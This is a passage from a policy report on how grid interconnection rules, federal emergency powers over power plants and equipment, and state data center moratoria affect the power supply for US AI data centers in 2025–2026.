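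The decision spared developers a federal rule that would have put them behind households and other businesses in a shortage, but it also took away a quick way to connect without bringing new supply. According to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), FERC left decisions about cutting data centers' power largely to the states. A state could be stricter than PJM or do nothing. Texas has already passed a law that lets its grid operator cut off new large loads in an emergency.

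### Why the grid operators filed in November

The June orders gave the grid operators 60 days to respond, until August 17, but most accounts of their proposals date from November. FERC probably extended the deadline. It had said it would consider pausing the cases for up to 90 days from the original deadline so that grid operators could work out proposals with their members. Ninety days from August 17 was Sunday, November 15, and the major operators filed on Monday, November 16. PJM's next filing in the separate co-location case was also due on August 17.

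In November PJM proposed to study large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Other grid operators concentrated on flexible loads, rules for customers who bring their own generating capacity, and publishing costs. Studying loads and power plants together was one of Wright's principles, but FERC had in mind 60 to 90 days for studying a load, so PJM will have to persuade FERC that the one-year combined review saves time overall.

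FERC normally has 60 days to act on filings under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, which covers changes a utility proposes itself. If the operators filed under that section, FERC's decisions would come around mid-January 2027. In early December the three co-location services were still unavailable in PJM, and a developer who applied for ordinary service there faced about the same wait as before Wright's proposal.

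Developers had gained more in the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains. In January 2026 FERC approved the pool's plan for 90-day studies of large loads that come with designated generation. The pool had proposed the change itself, so the federal government did not have to impose it.

### Whether FERC resisted the administration

Sorg and Paullin (2026) wrote in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC had not gone as far as the administration wanted but had put grid operators on a "short leash". Evidence supports both claims.

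FERC missed Wright's deadline, refused to write the national rule and did not take control of connections from the states. Commissioner Judy Chang, a Democrat, said FERC had not pursued the proposal's "broad assertion of jurisdictional authority". In October FERC rejected a plan for data centers in the country's largest power market, partly to protect state authority. In 2025 it had already rejected a tariff from Tri-State, a western power cooperative, as beyond its jurisdiction, so the October decision was not a sudden change of position.

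But Swett, whom Trump appointed, presented the June orders as the fastest way to carry out Wright's goals. A rule would have needed a formal proposal, a final version, probably a round of rehearing requests, and then filings from every utility. Swett pointed to a 2023 rule on connecting power plants, which still lacked full compliance three years later. All five commissioners supported the orders. Another Trump appointee, David LaCerte, wrote that he was "prepared to play jurisdictional hardball, if needed," and warned grid operators that FERC would impose its own solutions if theirs were inadequate.

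The second reading explains more of what FERC did. FERC adopted most of Wright's ideas for connecting data centers sooner but avoided the claim most likely to lose in court. The administration was also less focused on speed than its October proposal suggests. High electricity bills had become a political problem, and in March 2026 the White House got large technology companies to pledge to pay their own way. In October the Energy Department asked FERC for better tracking of delayed and canceled projects, so that the right customers pay for new power plants. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) calls the filing rare. FERC's objection to the auction also concerned costs, so delaying the auction was not clearly an act of defiance.

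Wright's version would have taken some decisions away from the states. FERC's more cautious version tries to make utilities and grid operators decide faster, which is fast-tracking rather than an override. States "hold the keys to energy infrastructure permits", as Commissioner David Rosner wrote, and a state that pauses permits for data centers can stop a project even if its grid study finishes quickly. Wright has separate emergency powers to keep old power plants running, but he cannot use them to connect new customers.

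### State objections and court challenges

FERC's retreat on jurisdiction addresses only one of the states' two main complaints. The other is about how customers share the cost of grid upgrades. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* that consumer advocates from five states said the June order for PJM failed to deal with this issue. Commissioner Lindsay See confirmed that FERC would keep spreading most of these costs across transmission customers. A state can charge data centers more in its retail rates, and more than half of the states had adopted special rates for large loads by June 2026. But a state cannot refuse to pass on transmission costs that FERC has approved, even if the data center causing them is in another state.

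FERC's choice of procedure also made informal bargaining harder. Chang noted that FERC's rules restrict off-the-record contact about pending cases, so commissioners cannot freely discuss them with state regulators. A group that wants to influence the outcome everywhere has to follow six cases at once.

Opponents cannot easily sue over the June show-cause orders yet, because FERC made only preliminary findings. The December 2025 co-location decision is ready for judicial review, because FERC has ruled on the rehearing requests. White & Case's lawyers see a weakness in FERC's evidence in the larger cases. FERC has to show that each grid operator's rules are unjust and unreasonable, but it drew most of its evidence from comments on a national proposal. A court could find that those comments don't prove much about New England or California.

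FERC's position on jurisdiction is fairly strong. In *New York v. FERC* (2002), the Supreme Court held that federal authority over interstate transmission extends beyond wholesale customers. In 2016, it allowed FERC to regulate practices that directly affect wholesale rates. On similar grounds, FERC can easily defend regulating a study that determines which upgrades customers pay for. Wright's broader claim would have been riskier because judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024, and the Federal Power Act expressly preserves state authority over retail sales. If FERC had written a national rule and lost in court, grid operators might have spent years preparing for requirements that never took effect.

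### How independent FERC is

FERC has five commissioners who serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. By statute, the president can remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection rests on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision that allowed Congress to bar the president from removing Federal Trade Commission members at will.

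The Court weakened that protection in 2025. In May it let Trump keep two members of federal labor and employment boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals, although similar statutes protected them. It issued similar orders for the Consumer Product Safety Commission in July and the Federal Trade Commission in September. It then agreed to reconsider *Humphrey's Executor* in *Trump v. Slaughter*, and at the December argument most of the justices seemed sympathetic to the president. The Court has suggested that the Federal Reserve is a special case, but it has not suggested the same about FERC.

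A president may be able to influence FERC without dismissing commissioners. Willie Phillips, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, resigned in April 2025, reportedly at the White House's request. The president also chooses the chairman from among the commissioners, and so controls much of the agenda. A February 2025 executive order requires independent agencies to send significant rules to the White House for review and bars their staff from taking legal positions that contradict the president's or the attorney general's. The review probably does not cover individual tariff cases like those of June 2026, but the restriction on legal positions could matter if Trump wanted FERC to claim more authority over grid connections.

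FERC is therefore less likely to repeat its 2018 decision, when Trump's own appointees unanimously rejected an Energy Secretary's plan. Commissioners who fear dismissal have a strong reason to find a version of a proposal they can accept. But the courts would still have to agree that FERC has the authority it claims, and the president cannot dismiss state utility commissioners.

A president who wanted to slow AI down could also use greater control over FERC. FERC could accept the market monitor's argument and let grid operators connect a data center only once there is enough generating capacity to serve it. In PJM, which had already fallen short of its reserve target in 2026, that could delay many projects for years.

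## Emergency powers over power plants and grid equipment

A faster grid study helps a developer only if there is enough electricity and equipment. The Trump administration has tried to get more of both with two laws. The Federal Power Act of 1935 lets the Energy Secretary order power plants to run in an emergency. By early December 2026, Secretary Wright had ordered at least seven aging plants to stay open, and had renewed one of those orders after losing in court. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president move an order to the front of a manufacturer's queue, or pay manufacturers to produce more. The administration does not appear to have used it to get an AI developer a turbine or a transformer.

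### What the energy emergency changed

Trump declared the national energy emergency in Executive Order 14156 on January 20, 2025. Under the National Emergencies Act, a declaration like this only activates emergency powers that Congress wrote into other statutes. Trump told agencies to look for any they could use, and the Interior Department created its 28-day environmental reviews in response. Trump's definition of energy included coal, gas, oil, uranium and hydropower but left out wind and solar, although solar plants are among the quickest to build.

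The Federal Power Act has its own test for an emergency, so Wright could keep power plants open without the declaration. The declaration mattered more under the Defense Production Act, where it let Trump waive several conditions on federal spending.

### How Wright kept retiring plants open

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order plants to generate electricity during a war or an emergency. The emergency can arise from a sudden increase in demand, from a shortage of electricity, power plants, lines or fuel, or from "other causes". An order that conflicts with environmental law expires within 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it. The Act also protects a company from environmental penalties and citizen suits over anything it must do to comply with the order.

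The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close at the end of May 2025. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had arranged replacements, and state regulators and the regional grid operator, MISO, had approved the plan. About a week before the closing date, Wright ordered the plant to stay available for 90 days. He issued the seventh such order on November 13, 2026 (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*).

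Wright used the same power over four more coal plants, in Washington, Indiana and Colorado, according to Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026).

| Plant | State | Approximate capacity kept open | First order |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.H. Campbell | Michigan | 1,420 megawatts | May 2025 |
| Eddystone (oil and gas) | Pennsylvania | 760 megawatts | May 2025 |
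| Centralia | Washington | 730 megawatts | December 2025 |
| R.M. Schahfer | Indiana | 850 megawatts | December 2025 |
| F.B. Culley | Indiana | 100 megawatts | December 2025 |
| Craig | Colorado | 450 megawatts | December 2025 |
| Stanton | Florida | 465 megawatts | June 2026 |

These plants total about 4.8 gigawatts, equal to between 5 and 14 percent of the growth in data center demand that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecast for 2023 to 2028. They contribute less than that in practice because old plants break down often. The Craig unit had failed days before Wright ordered it to stay available, so its owners first had to repair it.

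The Florida order has the clearest connection to AI. *DOE orders OUC's 465-MW coal unit in Florida to continue running* (Howland, 2026) reported that the department wanted the unit partly to serve "potential data centers", even though it rated Florida's long-term supply risk as normal.

Keeping old plants open is expensive. Consumers Energy had expected that its plan to close Campbell would save customers $600 million through 2040, according to Canary Media. Instead, the company has spent more than $300 million running the plant, Walton reported. Electricity sales recover part of that, and at a court hearing in May 2026 the company's lawyer put the net cost so far at $43 million. Michigan and other opponents estimated much more. Consumers Energy joined the case mainly to make sure it could charge the cost to Midwestern customers.

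### Why Campbell stayed open after Wright lost in court

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the first Campbell order in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. At the hearing, the government argued that it alone could decide whether an energy emergency existed, Inside Climate News reported. The judges ruled 3–0 against the government on September 11, 2026.

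Judge Pillard's opinion in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) relied partly on the order of the statute's provisions. Section 202(a) encourages utilities to plan together through regional grid operators. Section 202(b) lets FERC order a generator to connect and sell power, but only if a state or utility asks. Section 202(c), which requires no request, comes after both, and the court read it as a last resort. States have also decided for almost a century which plants to build and close. The court therefore limited the emergency power to cases where a risk of substantial harm requires "immediate action by DOE in particular, as opposed to by the states".

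Under this reading, Wright can still act in a heat wave or after a hurricane. He would have much more trouble justifying an order with a forecast of data center demand, because a state has time to plan for customers who have not arrived yet. The Florida order looks especially weak by that standard.

The ruling did not close Campbell, though. The order the judges struck down had expired in August 2025, and Wright had already replaced it several times. He issued the seventh order two months after the ruling. A coalition of states led by West Virginia asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision* (Howland, 2026) reports that in December the court rejected the department's own attempt to overturn the decision. Wright can still ask the Supreme Court to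 hear the case.

Opponents can now cite a precedent when they challenge the newer orders. But the first ruling came almost 16 months after the order it concerned, and each order lasts only 90 days. Unless courts rule faster, Wright can keep the plant running even if he loses every case.

### When emergency orders cut data centers off the grid

The same power can work against data centers. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reported that an October 2026 order from the department let a power distributor direct "large-load customers" to their backup supplies if necessary. The department had issued similar orders for Texas and the mid-Atlantic during a winter storm in January.

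Most data centers have diesel generators for blackouts, and air permits usually limit how many hours these can run. An emergency order can lift that limit. A data center with enough generators keeps working on its own power, which leaves more grid power for homes and hospitals. One with backup for only part of its load has to shut down some of its chips. These orders last hours or days, so developers lose little computing time, but they show that an administration committed to AI will still put households first when a blackout is imminent.

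### What the Defense Production Act allows

IFP and others wanted Trump to use the Defense Production Act for AI. Two parts of the act could affect the supply of electrical equipment.

Title I lets the government, or a company it authorizes, place a "rated" order with a manufacturer, which must fill it before ordinary orders. The manufacturer passes the rating on to its own suppliers, and the Act protects it from lawsuits by customers whose deliveries are delayed. The government can also allocate materials directly. It used Title I in January 2001, during California's power crisis, to make gas companies keep supplying a nearly bankrupt utility.

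In March 2026 Trump gave Wright Title I authority over energy contracts, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. The Interior Department published its own procedures for rated energy orders on December 4, in *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026). This authority is meant to maximize the domestic energy supply, so it could plausibly cover a turbine that will power a data center. It fits the data center itself badly, because a data center uses energy rather than supplying it. To cover chips or cooling equipment, the government would probably have to argue that the project was necessary for national defense.

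Title III lets the government buy equipment, commit to buying it later, or help pay for factories. The president must first determine that the product is essential to national defense and that industry will not supply it in time without help. Trump signed five such determinations on April 20, 2026, covering coal, petroleum, natural gas, grid equipment and large-scale energy infrastructure.

In the determination on grid equipment (2026), Trump found that the country's capacity to make transformers, high-voltage lines and similar parts was "dangerously limited". He cited the energy emergency to waive the Act's usual requirements for Title III spending. The equipment list does not include gas turbines, though the determination on large-scale infrastructure might cover them.

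### Where the money went

A determination makes spending legal but provides no money. Biden made one for transformers in 2022, and they were still scarce when Trump made his. Congress did appropriate $1 billion for the Act in July 2025. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) describe these energy projects:

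| Use | Announced amount |
|---|---|
| Upgrades to 13 coal plants | Up to $425 million |
| Gasoline and diesel production | $150 million |
| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | Up to $75 million |
| Transmission upgrades in Virginia and West Virginia | Up to $50 million |
| Constitution gas pipeline, from Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |

Only the transmission project, about 7 percent of the total, improves the electric grid. The department expects it to add 290 megawatts of transmission capacity over two years, a little more than half of what the farmland campus would need. Its funding also partly replaces other federal money, because a Biden-era grant program was running out, according to *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* (Boudreau, 2026). None of the five projects is a transformer factory, a turbine factory or a data center.

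Neither department appears to have announced a Title I priority order for any of these, either. The Act's most important use on AI so far was in a 2023 Biden order, which relied on another part of the Act to make developers report their largest training runs to the government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

The administration may do more if Congress pays for it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon requested $30.4 billion for the Act for fiscal 2027, nearly 100 times the previous year's amount. But most of the Act's powers were set to expire on December 11, 2026, under the stopgap funding bill described in ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. A House bill would extend them for five years and add conditions on the use of Title I, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

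### How long turbines, transformers and electricians take

GE Vernova's gas turbines were reportedly sold out beyond 2030, so a buyer who orders a large one in December 2026 may wait more than four years. The company planned to raise its output from about 20 gigawatts a year in mid-2026 to 24 in 2028. Manufacturers have expanded cautiously because many built too much capacity during a boom in gas plants around 2000 and then lost their customers. A government promise to buy turbines could reduce their fear of overbuilding again, and Title III allows such promises.

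The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power plant to the grid. It expected imports to provide about 80 percent of the country's large transformers that year. Waits were still several years long in 2026, according to SAFE, a group that campaigns for energy security.

Trump may have made this shortage worse in August 2026, when he declared another national emergency, over foreign equipment in the power grid. The order lets the Energy Department restrict some imports and could force utilities to replace equipment they already use (Miller, 2026, *Trump order could force US utilities to replace foreign power equipment*). Law360's *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos* reported that industry lawyers expected the order to make projects slower and more expensive.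 Protecting the grid this way could therefore delay AI, which the government also treats as a security matter.

Skilled workers are also scarce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 81,000 openings for electricians every year until 2034, mostly to replace people who retire or change jobs. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, estimated that the whole construction industry needed to attract about 349,000 additional workers in 2026. A priority order might move a crew from a hospital project to a data center, but it cannot shorten the four or five years that an apprenticeship usually takes.

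### Moving turbines to AI or making more of them

Suppose manufacturers can deliver 20 gigawatts of gas turbines to American buyers each year. Data center developers have ordered 8 gigawatts and utilities 12, but the developers want 15 gigawatts, which is within the roughly 7 to 18 gigawatts of annual growth that the Lawrence Berkeley forecast implies.

With priority orders, the government could almost immediately move 7 gigawatts of turbines a year from the utilities to the developers, enough to power 14 campuses the size of the one on the farmland. The factories would still make 20 gigawatts a year, and the utilities would get 5. If the utilities had planned to use half of their lost turbines to serve data centers through the grid, AI's net gain would be only 3.5 gigawatts a year.

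Suppose instead that the government helps pay for new factories, which add 4 gigawatts a year from the fourth year onward, about the same as GE Vernova's planned increase. AI gains nothing for the first three years. By the end of the sixth year, the new factories have delivered 12 gigawatts, and no other customer has lost a turbine. Priority orders would have given AI a net 21 gigawatts by then, but left everyone else 21 gigawatts short.

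A president who wanted computing power within one term would therefore choose priority orders. Utilities would then build fewer plants for homes and ordinary businesses, and voters would notice because electricity bills are already a political problem. This may be one reason the administration has apparently not used its Title I authority over energy for AI.

### How much a power shortage slows AI

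Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company's main problem was finding powered buildings for its chips, and that some chips might sit in storage without them. Around the same time, Morgan Stanley estimated that new American data centers would need 69 gigawatts through 2028. It expected about 15 gigawatts to come from available grid capacity and 10 from projects already under construction, leaving a shortfall of 44. Because the shortfall compares what developers want with what they had secured by 2025, it overstates how much computing power will never get built.

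A power shortage can also leave a lot of room for growth. In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI compared four possible limits on training runs: power, chips, data and the time it takes to move information between chips. Power was the tightest, but Epoch estimated that it would still allow a training run in 2030 with about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's. Power would have to be much scarcer than Epoch estimated to stop AI progress in the next few years.

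### Whether developers can pay their way past it

In late 2025, Epoch's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* argued that power was unlikely to slow American AI much, because developers could build gas plants on site, add solar panels and batteries, or use the grid flexibly, and could afford to pay far more than other customers.

IFP's figures on the cost of chips and power support this argument. A developer who paid three times the normal price for power would spend about $4,500 more per chip over four years. Leaving the chip idle for one year would waste more than twice that amount. That is why xAI rented turbines on trailers, and why other developers have ordered fuel cells, truck-sized engines and converted jet engines. In December 2025, the data center company Crusoe agreed to buy 1.2 gigawatts of turbines from Boom Supersonic, a startup founded to build airliners.

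Higher bids have part of the effect of a priority order, since a developer who outbids a utility for a turbine takes it from that utility. But high prices also bring in suppliers like Boom, which a priority order does not, and they give established manufacturers a reason to expand without help from the Defense Production Act.

This argument is strong for the largest AI companies over several years. It is weaker for a particular site in a particular year, because even a rich developer needs a gas pipeline, an air permit and people to install the equipment. It also doesn't apply to universities and small companies that cannot pay triple for power. A long shortage would probably leave more of the country's computing power with the few companies that build frontier models, a poor result for people who hoped the shortage would slow those companies down.

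## State moratoria and the limits of federal preemption

A developer that buys its own turbines usually still needs a state permit to run them. On July 14, 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, stopped the state from issuing environmental permits to large data centers. The governors of Texas and Oregon ordered their own pauses within months. Trump condemned the New York and Texas pauses, but by early December his administration did not appear to have sued any state or cut its funding over a pause. Congress could override such pauses by statute, but the president probably cannot do so with his existing powers.

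### What New York paused

Hochul's Executive Order 62 requires the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to pause certain permit applications for data centers that use or could use at least 50 megawatts. The law firm DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that the pause covers only discretionary permit applications that the department had not already found complete. Facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt, as is Empire AI, a state-backed university computing consortium. Towns and counties can still issue their own permits.

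The pause lasts until another agency, the Department of Public Service, finishes a statewide study of how data centers affect energy, water, air and noise. Hochul's office expected the study to take up to a year, but Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* points out that the order sets no time limit.

Suppose the company with the 500-megawatt farmland campus chooses a site in upstate New York. It can still ask the town to rezone the land and the grid operator to study the connection, but it cannot get an air permit for its turbines during the pause. If it already expected to wait four years for grid upgrades, it may lose no time, because it can apply after the pause and have its permits before grid power arrives. If it planned to run on its own turbines from the start, as xAI did, it could lose the whole year.

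The legislature had already passed a stricter bill on June 4, by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would stop state permits for a year for new data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). It would also impose renewable-energy and labor requirements on facilities as small as 5 megawatts. It is milder than the order in that it exempts projects that have started construction, while the order can stop a half-built data center that still needs a permit.

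Hochul had not acted on the bill by September 2, when *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026) listed it among hundreds awaiting her decision. She does not appear to have signed or vetoed it since. The Rockland County Business Journal had predicted a veto because of the order. Signing the bill would still put the pause on firmer legal ground, because a governor cannot amend a statute by executive order. A New York statute sets deadlines for environmental permits, so a developer could ask a state court to enforce them despite the order.

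Developers had requested nearly 12 gigawatts of grid connections in New York by May 2026, more than 8 of which had joined the queue in 2025, according to Linklaters. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the halted projects at $10 billion. The Paducah project involves more than $100 billion for 1.8 gigawatts, and at that rate 12 gigawatts would cost over $650 billion. The two estimates may not count the same things, but the gap suggests that few of New York's requests were close to construction, and many were probably speculative. New York was also never a main location for the largest AI data centers, which developers have mostly put in states such as Virginia, Texas and Ohio.

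### Pauses in other states and counties

AI advocates feared that Hochul would embolden Democrats elsewhere (Long and Webb, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, 2026). The next governor to act was a Republican, Greg Abbott of Texas, who on August 3 halted approvals for data centers until regulators had audited every project seeking to join the state's grid. The audit covers developers' tax breaks, electricity and water use (ABC13 Houston, *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed*, 2026). About 300 large data centers could face delays, but many other projects fell outside the order (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026).

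Abbott extended the pause to state environmental permits on September 21 (Hawkins, 2026, *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*). Regulators were reviewing those permits again by November 18 (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). This part of the pause lasted about two months, which most developers can wait out. It began six weeks before the November election and ended about two weeks after it, but the timing may be a coincidence, because the grid operator had planned to finish its audit by December.

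| State | What the measure pauses | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York, order | State environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more | In force |
| New York, bill | State permits for new data centers of 20 megawatts or more | Apparently still unsigned |
| Texas, grid | Approvals for data centers seeking a grid connection | Audit due in December |
| Texas, environment | State environmental permits | Reviews resumed in November |
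| Oregon | Data center permits statewide | In force in late October |
| Maine | New data centers until November 2027 | Governor vetoed the bill |

Umatilla, a town that wants data centers, resisted the pause that Oregon Governor Tina Kotek ordered. The town has more than 20 data center projects in operation or development, about a fifth of the state's total. In October its city council declared a state of emergency over the tax revenue the town might lose and authorized the city manager to seek remedies in court, according to Heatmap's *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026).

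Jones Day reported that by July at least 14 states had considered statewide pauses on data centers or similar restrictions. In September, Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) named Arizona, Kansas, New Hampshire, Ohio and Oklahoma as likely to follow. State legislators also became less interested in attracting the industry. Among the data center bills reviewed in Bernard's *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (2026), the share offering new or larger incentives fell from 32 to 11 percent in a year.

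Local pauses are far more common. The Cato Institute counted 116 municipalities with moratoria at the end of June 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* put the national total above 300 in October. The two counts may use different definitions, so comparing them could exaggerate the growth. The most important local vote was probably in September, when the board of Loudoun County, at the center of Northern Virginia's data center cluster, agreed to pause new applications (DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*).

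### How the Trump administration responded

Trump attacked New York's order the day after Hochul signed it and accused her of acting for political reasons (Combs, 2026, *Trump condemns New York's data centre ban amid AI boom*). He then called the Texas pause a mistake. Abbott defended it, citing the power grid and water supplies (Jones, 2026, *Texas Gov. Abbott defends data center pause*). On August 31, Trump wrote that communities that reject data centers would "end up being backwards and poor", Reason reported.

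The administration had a stronger tool against state AI laws but had chosen not to use it against data center rules. In December 2025 Trump signed an order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold part of their federal broadband money. It also told White House advisers to draft a bill that would preempt state AI laws. The bill was supposed to leave alone state laws on child safety, on a state's own use of AI, and on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", except through permitting reforms that apply generally.

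This exception limits only what the advisers may propose to Congress. It is not a promise to leave states alone, and Trump can change his mind. But it suggests that the White House saw data center siting as a separate issue from rules about AI models, and a more sensitive one.

In May 2025 the House passed an earlier proposal that went further, a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws. Center for American Progress Action argued that it would also have covered laws that restrict or tax AI data centers. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban that July. The White House's 2026 policy framework again asked Congress to preempt state AI rules and called for faster construction, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. No bill to end New York's pause appears to have advanced. Meanwhile, the White House tried to make data centers less unpopular,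 for example with the companies' pledge to pay for their own power.

### What Congress could do

Congress could preempt a pause like New York's, because its power over interstate commerce easily covers data centers that serve customers across the country. The difficulty is in how Congress writes the statute.

In 1992 Congress barred states from authorizing sports betting. New Jersey wanted to legalize it, and in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) the Supreme Court struck down the federal law. The Court reasoned that under the Constitution, Congress may regulate people and companies directly but may not give orders to state legislatures. The Court had already applied this anti-commandeering rule to state and local officials in *Printz v. United States* (1997), when it ruled that Congress could not make sheriffs run background checks on gun buyers.

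A federal law that only barred states from pausing data center permits would look a lot like the betting law. A safer version would give companies a federal right to build and run data centers that meet certain standards, regardless of state law. In *Murphy*, the Supreme Court approved of statutes like this and cited airline deregulation as an example, because Congress had freed airlines from state price controls.

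With such a right, the farmland campus could go ahead despite New York's pause. Congress still could not order New York's officials to process the application. It would have to let the campus run without a state permit or have the EPA issue a permit instead. The Supreme Court has allowed the second approach since 1981, when it held that Congress may let states choose between enforcing federal standards themselves and leaving enforcement to a federal agency.

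A milder model is the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which Christian Britschgi cited in Reason as a precedent for federal action against local land-use rules. The act leaves decisions about cell towers with local governments but does not let them ban wireless service. They must decide within a reasonable time and give written reasons for a refusal, and the company can challenge the refusal in court. A similar law for data centers would prevent indefinite pauses but still let a county reject a particular site.

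So Congress has several workable options, and *Murphy* would mostly affect how it drafts the law. *America's AI future needs a national strategy*, in the Daily Journal, argues that Congress should use them because the founders designed the federal government to solve problems that states cannot solve separately. Each county has a reason to send data centers to the next one, even if the whole country would benefit. The same reasoning could justify forcing a county to accept almost any unpopular project, so it is unlikely to persuade people who live near the site.

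### Energy and air pollution law

Without a new statute, the administration would have to find an existing federal law that conflicts with New York's pause. The pause is unlikely to conflict with the Federal Power Act, because the Act leaves siting to the states. FERC accepted this when it ordered faster grid studies.

Federal law protects interstate gas pipelines from state opposition much more than it protects data centers. A company with FERC's approval can build a pipeline over a state's objection and take private land for it. But New York blocked the Constitution pipeline in 2016 by refusing a certificate under the Clean Water Act.

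The Clean Air Act may help developers because it requires a permitting agency to grant or deny a preconstruction permit for a major source of pollution within one year of a complete application. The farmland campus's turbines would probably count as a major source. If New York's pause ran past a year, the company could argue that the state had missed a federal deadline. At most, winning would force the state to make a decision, and the state could still refuse the permit for a good reason.

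### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long read that grant as an implied limit on states, even where Congress has passed no law. Under this doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, a state usually may not favor its own businesses over those from other states. A court can also strike down an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

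New York's pause treats in-state and out-of-state developers alike, so a claim of discrimination would be difficult. A challenger could point to the exemption for Empire AI, but the Supreme Court has been more tolerant of laws that favor public bodies than of laws that favor local companies. Empire AI is an imperfect fit for the public category because it includes private universities.

The burden argument is also weak. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though almost all the affected farms were in other states. A one-year pause on building inside New York interferes with other states much less. Companies can still build in Ohio, and New Yorkers can use AI models that run there.

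Developers have mostly used other arguments, and they have sued local governments rather than states. DC Blox sued Nashville in August over a moratorium that stopped a data center next to the city's zoo, claiming violations of the company's rights to due process and equal protection. Heatmap's *Data Center Moratoria Are ‘Unconstitutional,’ Lawsuits Claim* (2026) describes similar federal cases against Wixom, Michigan, and Urbana, Ohio. Courts usually uphold land-use rules against such claims if the government had any reasonable basis for them. In 2002, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation.

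But a developer can get a moratorium dropped without winning in court. Hill County, Texas, adopted the state's first countywide moratorium in May 2026 and dropped it soon after a developer sued. Daniel Metzger of Columbia Law School told Heatmap that these lawsuits are fairly cheap to bring and impose real costs on local governments. New York State, which has hundreds of lawyers, would be much harder to pressure this way.

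### Federal money

Congress can attach conditions to federal grants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold 5 percent of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. The conditions must be clear, relate to the purpose of the grant, and leave states a real choice. In 2012 the Court found that Congress had left states no real choice when it threatened to withhold all their Medicaid money, which was more than 10 percent of the average state's budget.

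Congress could therefore offer New York a modest sum to lift its pause, or withhold one if it refused. A president has much less freedom, because only Congress can create such conditions or authorize an agency to do so. The threatened loss can also be too small to change a state's decision. New York's entire share of the broadband program that Trump used in his December 2025 order was about $665 million, paid over several years, while the state spends more than $250 billion a year. A governor who believed that voters wanted the pause could afford to lose the money.

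### Emergency powers

An emergency order to keep an old power plant running does not give a new data center an air permit. The Defense Production Act protects companies from some liability when they comply with priority orders, and the administration could argue that this protection also covers a company that starts its turbines without a state permit. But the provision does not mention state permits, and courts have been reluctant to read such broad powers into general language.

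In April 2020, Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to keep meatpacking plants open as local health officials were closing them because of Covid-19. The Agriculture Department does not appear to have issued a binding order to any plant, so the courts never settled whether such an order could override local health rules.

Opponents of data centers take seriously the possibility that the president could use emergency authority to displace state or local rules on the facilities, including zoning. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power* proposes a law stating that he cannot. Such a law would remove the uncertainty, but Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

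### Whether a pause slows AI or moves it

Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) argues that demand for computing continues after a ban and the facility "simply goes elsewhere". The research firm SemiAnalysis assessed the effect of local moratoria project by project. Developers had planned about 21 gigawatts of data centers in areas with moratoria, Tom's Hardware reported, but SemiAnalysis expected delays at only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts. Most moratoria did not cover the project's site, applied to a permit the project did not need, or came too late.

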